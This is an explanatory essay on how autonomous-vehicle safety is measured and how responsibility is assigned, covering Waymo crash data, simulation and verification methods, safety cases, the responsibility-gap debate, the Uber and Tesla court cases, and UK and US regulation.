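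The study is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the accounts of the crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such accounts. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the damage recorded elsewhere on the form indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7, which Jang attributes to the operators' wording. People might make fewer such mistakes, but they would be reading the same wording.

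Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In Jang's sample, somebody was hurt in 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66 percent of similar human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes did. This answers the objection well for crash rates as a whole, but some of the reduction in injuries must still come from empty seats.

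These checks cover only Waymo. Other companies report their crashes but not their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues consider reading even Waymo's crash accounts by hand unsustainable as fleets grow.

### What a crash rate leaves out

Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study includes freeways, where Waymo later had to stop its service. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

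A crash rate also omits harm that happens without a crash. The ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during the San Francisco blackout doesn't count, and a car that passes a stopped school bus counts only if it hits someone. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a robotaxi stops in the road and two other cars collide while avoiding it. Police data likewise leave out human drivers whose cars weren't touched, so the comparison is fair, but it can't show whether robotaxis cause this kind of crash more often than human drivers do.

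*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of reported incidents, including blocked emergency crews, flooded streets, and cars that failed to yield to pedestrians. Waymo told CNN that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably correct, but it doesn't show whether human taxi drivers would have blocked as many ambulances. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles, told CNN that robotaxis replace one set of transport problems with another.

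Developers could set separate limits on, for example, the number of minutes that emergency vehicles lose per million miles and the number of violations per stopped school bus. They would then have to decide what to do if a new version crashes less often but blocks more ambulances.

### How realistic is the simulator?

Developers cannot collect enough road miles before a first release to justify it, so they rely heavily on simulation. Simulation can also supply evidence about events too rare to measure on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the accuracy of the reconstructions and of the remaining driver's simulated behaviour.

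Developers can measure a simulator's realism with a paired test. They drive a real car through a scene, rebuild the scene in the simulator, run the same driving software there, and compare what the two cars did. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* reports that Waabi, a Canadian developer, scores its simulator at 99.7 percent realism using its own version of this test. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, says the score reflects how closely a car's driving in the simulator matches its driving in the real world.

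The meaning of the remaining 0.3 percent depends on the formula. If it were a share of the distance travelled, the two cars would end up 30 centimetres apart after 100 metres. That hardly matters on an empty road, but it could be enough for a car to clip a cyclist. An average can also hide a few scenes in which the simulated car brakes and the real one doesn't. And a developer can only make the comparison for scenes it has driven for real. This excludes most of the dangerous scenes that simulation is attractive for, such as a tornado, which nobody can stage to check whether the simulated version is realistic.

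Urtasun thinks developers should have to prove their simulator is realistic before regulators accept its results. Waymo says its World Model is the most realistic so far on internal benchmarks, but it hasn't published a comparable score. Missy Cummings told Axios that using simulated data both to build such models and to validate them is "the ultimate in hubris". Koopman asked where the "ground truth" is if one AI system tests another. Paired tests partly address both concerns, because one test in each pair is real rather than simulated.

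### Why open-loop scores mislead

The easiest test to run is an open-loop one, which needs no simulator and usually reports the average distance between the planned and recorded paths. Suppose a test has 100 recorded moments. The driver continues at a steady speed in 99 of them and brakes for a child in the other. Network A always plans to continue at its present speed. Its path is off by 0.1 metres in each of the 99 ordinary moments and by 10 metres when the driver brakes, so its average error is about 0.2 metres. Network B brakes for the child but is off by 0.5 metres every time. Network A's average error is less than half of Network B's, even though Network A would hit the child.

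Guan and colleagues warn that open-loop tests may reward this kind of shortcut, in which a network relies on the car's own motion, and that they can't measure how well a car recovers from its own mistakes. In 2024 results from Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short simulated routes, a system with a smaller open-loop error drove worse than one with a larger error, as had happened with ChauffeurNet. UniAD, a well-known system, planned paths that were on average 0.73 metres from the expert's, but it succeeded on only 16 percent of the routes when it drove them itself. A version of another system, TCP, planned paths that were on average 1.70 metres from the expert's and succeeded on 30 percent.

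As a compromise, some benchmarks carry out the network's plan for a few seconds in a real recorded scene. This allows large tests with real camera images, but the other vehicles only replay their recorded paths. Guan and colleagues recommend comparing systems only on the same kind of test.

Outsiders can run closed-loop tests too, if a developer gives them access. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving competence. It crashed about once every 330 miles (0.00301 crashes per mile), roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The tests also exposed dangerous scenarios that the researchers hadn't known about. The results show that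 an outside tester can find serious faults before a system carries passengers, though the figures don't measure the safety of commercial robotaxis.

### Proving properties of a network

Tests cover only the situations that someone tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input within a stated range, and researchers have produced such proofs for small networks. In 2017 a team at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that checks whether a property holds for every input in such a range. They applied it to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and produced one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong turn to the left.

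These networks contained units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If someone fixes which units are at zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, and a computer can quickly check whether any input breaks the rule. But each network had 300 such units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex worked with the linear part first and split a unit into its two cases only when it had to. The team proved, for example, that for inputs within exact limits, a network would advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. Reluplex also found an input that broke one other rule.

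Each of these networks had about 13,000 weights. Newer programs can handle far more, and an annual competition for them has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But the properties they check are narrower, typically that the classifier's answer won't change if someone very slightly alters the pixels of one particular picture. The driving network that NVIDIA puts into cars has about 2 billion weights, and nobody has published a proof that a network of that kind drives safely on public roads.

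The main difficulty is stating what to prove, and faster computers wouldn't remove it. The aircraft networks received distances and speeds, so engineers could define "near and approaching from the left" exactly. A driving network receives millions of pixels, and no formula separates all the images with a pedestrian from all those without one. Proof is therefore more useful for the simple onboard checks around the network, such as the rule for a safe following distance.

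### What goes into a safety case

A safety case connects all this evidence to a claim. The top claim might be that a particular software version, in a particular car, presents no unreasonable risk on the streets of Phoenix. The developer divides it into smaller claims about hazards and supports each with evidence that has to meet a set limit. Waymo's safety case describes the system, the methods and measures the company uses to test it, and the results. Its criteria cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service.

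Suppose one of the smaller claims is that the car stops for school buses, and the evidence is 500 simulated encounters without a violation. The formula from the RAND calculation gives 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below −ln 0.05 / 500, or about 0.6 percent. A fleet that meets 10,000 stopped buses a month could still pass about 60 of them illegally. The bound also assumes that the 500 encounters resemble those on the street, including the angles from which the bus's lights are hard to see. A reviewer should question the number and the assumption, then decide whether 0.6 percent is low enough.

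Someone also has to decide how safe the whole system must be. Waymo cites a RAND study which modelled the early release of cars only slightly safer than human drivers and found that it would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is persuasive if only the average matters and the developer knows that its cars are slightly safer, but developers usually don't know this before release. The new cars may also injure people who would not otherwise have been in a crash, including pedestrians who never agreed to the trade-off.

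The company normally approves the release itself. UL 4600 calls for an assessor who is independent of the developers but may work for the same company. Waymo says its decisions combine numerical criteria, expert judgement and formal safety governance. It requires a safety case to justify each release beforehand, and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether the process worked.

### Every update reopens the case

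Waymo says it evaluates every new combination of software and hardware before release. Retraining can cause regressions anywhere, so a test the old network passed is only weak evidence about the new one. The team can keep the list of hazards and the description of the operating domain, but it has to rerun the simulations and compare the results with the previous version's.

The road record doesn't transfer well to a new version either. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions, and the company explains that separating them would weaken the statistics. If a new version drove 10 million miles before being replaced, it would be in about 0.11 serious-injury crashes at Waymo's average rate. A version ten times as dangerous would be expected to have 1.1, but would still have a one-in-three chance of having none. Less severe crashes and the Critic's reports of poor driving give an earlier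 warning, but only of faults that show up in them.

Developers can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few cars first and monitoring them before updating the rest of the fleet. This works best for faults that appear often. A fault that occurs only around stopped school buses may not appear during a trial in the summer holidays, and the release that led to Waymo's school-bus recall dates from 20 August.

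## Who answers for what a learned driving system does

When software hurts someone, people want to know whom to blame and who should pay. If a written rule caused the harm, they can start with whoever wrote or approved the rule. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone is responsible in the same way when the behaviour comes from training. Courts and legislators have had to assign responsibility in the meantime.

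### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that sometimes nobody is responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody normally has this control. The maker specifies how the machine behaves, and the operating manual passes control to the user. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, its user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
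3. The maker of a learning machine can't fully specify or predict its behaviour, which comes from experience and is stored in weights that nobody can read.
4. The user often can't control it either, because the machine has more information than the user or acts too fast to supervise.
5. Some harms will therefore happen that nobody controlled well enough to be rightly held responsible for.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since delivery. Matthias doesn't think society can give up such machines, so he concludes that morality and law have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

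The third step fits the lift better than a car. The lift keeps learning while in use, whereas a driving network's weights normally stay fixed until the developer sends a new version. The developer can therefore test the exact network that will drive, but still can't predict what it will do at every junction, so the premise holds in a weaker form.

### Choices, costs and blame

Critics of the argument reply that even if makers don't control each manoeuvre, they choose the training data, operating domain and onboard checks, and decide when to release the system. Uber's engineers chose to delay emergency braking by one second, and the company chose to put one operator in each test car instead of two. Anyone who makes such a choice carelessly can deserve blame for the result. Matthias accepts a version of this in a footnote, writing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning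 lifts without proper warnings.

He also objects that statistics don't amount to control. Knowing that 97 percent of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that the next one will. But courts often hold people responsible for risks whose victims they couldn't have predicted. A driver who speeds past a school every morning doesn't know which child will step into the road. A developer that releases a car expecting it to pass one stopped school bus in 200 can't excuse itself by saying it didn't foresee which bus.

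This reply doesn't cover a case where everyone chose reasonably and the car still killed someone in a way that no sensible test would have revealed. Nobody would then deserve blame, but such cases are not new. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, through nobody's fault, and notes that society bears the cost. Learned controllers may make such cases more common, to an extent that depends partly on how well developers test.

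A victim can also receive money without anyone deserving blame. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm that a defect causes even if it took reasonable care. An insurer pays because it has agreed to. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. If we separate them, his argument supports the narrower conclusion that there may be no one to blame for some harms, even though the victims can be compensated.

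The narrower gap can still matter to a bereaved family that wants an explanation or an apology. Compensation isn't automatic either. Someone who sues a manufacturer usually has to show that the product was defective, which is difficult if only the developer has the sensor recordings and the network.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, want designers to prevent responsibility gaps before anyone gets hurt. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners supported the principle without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't have meaningful control, while someone far from the scene may have it. They propose two necessary conditions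 for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. One can check this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its answers were mostly right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A car that brakes for the shadow of a footbridge fails in the same way, because it responds to something that gives nobody a reason to brake.

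Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. Being in a position to understand these things is enough. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so there is a responsibility gap.

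The idea of tracing comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because the crash traces back to an earlier decision to drink and drive.

#### A supervising driver

If a Level 2 car steers towards a motorcycle it hasn't detected while the driver is looking at a phone, it isn't responding to the driver's reasons for avoiding a crash. Yet the car seems to meet both conditions, since the driver can override it and the manufacturer has told the driver to supervise. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to cars that switch between human and automated driving, such as those with Tesla's Autopilot. They use a traffic psychology model that separates planning a trip, choosing manoeuvres and handling the controls. A supervising driver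 may choose the destination but have little influence on how the car moves in the next two seconds.

Tracing depends on whether the driver can understand the car's abilities, which is difficult if even the manufacturer doesn't know which roundabouts the car will get wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want evidence that drivers are able and motivated to do their part, and they suggest new training and licensing. The research on attention gives little reason to expect that most drivers can do their part for long. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that designers must make it reasonably easy for users to check whether a system allows them to meet their obligations. If designers don't, some of the responsibility traces back to them.

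#### A robotaxi

A robotaxi passenger's wish to arrive sooner should not override traffic law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think automated cars should always follow the official rules of the road and sometimes unwritten conventions. By this standard, Waymo's cars failed to track the relevant reasons when they passed stopped school buses. Developers can improve tracking by changing the car's surroundings as well as its software, for example with separate lanes for cars that can't interact safely with cyclists. Keeping cars off freeways has a similar effect.

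The people who could meet the tracing condition work for the company. Those who approve a release need to know what the car can and can't do and accept responsibility for it, but they don't have to understand every weight. Remote assistants are less able to meet the condition because they know so little about the scene. Much of the responsibility for a wrong answer like the one about the school bus in Austin probably belongs to whoever designed the prompt and decided that one answer was enough.

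The account does not settle which reasons are relevant or how reliably the car must respond to them. Somebody has to decide, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good behaviour. A company that knowingly trained its cars to roll through stop signs could satisfy both conditions, and it would be clear who was to blame.

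### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

The safety operator of the Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 was the only person to face criminal charges over the death. She had been looking down when the car hit Herzberg. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

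The operator was the easiest person to prosecute because her job was to watch the road, and the phone records and cabin video showed that she hadn't done it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, while some civil liability requires only a causal role. Many people at Uber had shared the decisions about braking, staffing and oversight, which makes it hard to prove that any one of them committed a crime.

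The tracing condition would include Uber's managers as well as the operator, because they knew that other operators had used their phones and were in a position to understand the danger of leaving an operator to watch alone. The case also shows that compensation and blame can be decided separately. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, while the criminal case took more than five years and ended with one employee's conviction.

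### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

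The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what each side knew. McGee accepted that it was his job to watch the road and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but it didn't sound an alert about them or apply its emergency brakes. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system.

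Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025). The claims of defective design and inadequate warnings went to the jury. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was more than 42 million dollars, and the jury added 200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for 60 million.

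Autopilot in 2019 was not an end-to-end network, so the verdict doesn't directly test the law on learned controllers. But the plaintiffs' approach could also work against a learned controller. They could criticise two human choices, where Tesla let drivers use the software and how the company monitored them, without explaining the software's internal calculations.

Tesla's supporters say the jury expected too much of the company. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined, points out that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when it was made. It argues that no car from 2019 would have prevented the crash, that buyers wouldn't have expected a car to brake while they were pressing the accelerator, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

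The argument about false alarms is reasonable, since Uber's engineers faced the same problem, but it doesn't apply to a geographical limit. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, so the limit would have enforced its own instruction. It's less clear whether the limit would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that it wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

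Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would reduce Tesla's total from about $243 million to about $170 million. In September, the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M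 Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Few such cases reach a jury. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit that Tesla settled before trial, over a 2023 crash into a parked fire engine. A settlement can compensate a family without a public decision about who was at fault.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

British legislators decided who should answer for self-driving cars before such cars were common. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the car drives. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

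The person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, prosecutors can't charge this person with offences that arise from the way it drives, such as running a red light. The user must still stay fit to drive and take over if the car issues a "transition demand". The demand has to allow enough time to take over, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. If a car doesn't need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

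Regulators can fine an authorised company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if it contributes to a death or serious injury. Companies therefore have a legal reason to take care with the choices that Matthias's critics emphasise, including what they tell the government before release.

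The protection doesn't apply to drivers of Level 2 cars. Someone in Britain who did what McGee did would still legally be the driver. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that a network was defective. Insurers have more money and expertise than victims to dispute responsibility, though they will still need the developer's data.

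### A traffic ticket without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo car after an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because the state's system for moving violations was designed for human drivers. But in Austin, the school district was already issuing citations for Waymo's school-bus violations that autumn.

Since 1 July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must report the notice to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can use it as evidence when deciding whether to investigate the company or restrict its permit. The DMV used its power to restrict permits in November, when it barred Waymo from freeways.

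This system suits a fleet better than ordinary tickets would. A fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a company with hundreds of thousands of trips a week, but a restriction on its permit can affect every car. The DMV has to interpret the notices carefully, however. Ten notices in a month would be a terrible record for one human driver, while for a thousand cars they might mean excellent driving or just that few officers were watching. The system also depends on the DMV acting when it sees a pattern.

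### Recalls for software that keeps changing

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards, and regulators don't approve the cars before they go on sale. If a manufacturer later determines that its cars have a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall.

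This law can deal with learned controllers because it covers defects in performance. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, without identifying their engineering cause. The same reasoning would let NHTSA act on driving software that repeatedly fails around school buses, without identifying which weights are responsible.

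Members of the public can start the process too. In September 2026, someone asked NHTSA to investigate claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones, and supplied three links to videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The agency opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the request, so it hasn't found a defect. People can request an investigation before anyone is hurt. Tesla likewise recalled its rolling-stop function when nobody had crashed because of it.

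Frequent updates make recalls harder to interpret. A developer may release a correction before it decides that the original behaviour was a safety defect, as Waymo did with its school-bus update. This protects the public better than delaying the repair until the paperwork is ready. But the company is the first to judge whether an update is a routine improvement or a recall, and outsiders may not hear of a fault that it classes as routine.

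A recall also covers a particular version of the software. By the time investigators examine that version, the cars may be running a newer network with different faults. Investigators need the developer to have kept the old version, the data used to test it and a record of which cars ran it. Otherwise they can't tell a failed correction from a new problem.

### When nobody in the car can take over

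Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, of how the company had certified them. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the cars have no conventional mirrors and no permanently attached, conventional controls such as a steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator.

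Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable federal standard, but some federal standards were written for cars with drivers. The one for light-vehicle brakes, for example, calls for a foot control. A manufacturer might argue that such a requirement has no purpose in a car without a driver, or ask NHTSA for an exemption, as Zoox did for its own vehicle. NHTSA wants to see the technical data behind Tesla's certification and will consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply. The agency hasn't concluded that Tesla broke any rule.

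If a Cybercab crashes, Tesla can't blame the driver, as it is doing in the Benavides appeal. The Florida jury in that case assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver, but a Cybercab passenger has no steering wheel and no duty to watch the road. Tesla builds the car, trains its network, certifies it and runs the service, so it holds nearly all the roles that would otherwise be split among a driver, an owner and a manufacturer. Another motorist or someone who tampered with the car might still share the blame for a particular crash.

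Removing the controls also removes a way to prevent the crash, because a person can use a brake pedal to stop a car when its software makes a mistake. Anyone who treats the brake pedal requirement as inapplicable should therefore be able to show what replaces the pedal. Tesla's backup computer is only a partial replacement because it runs a copy of the same network.
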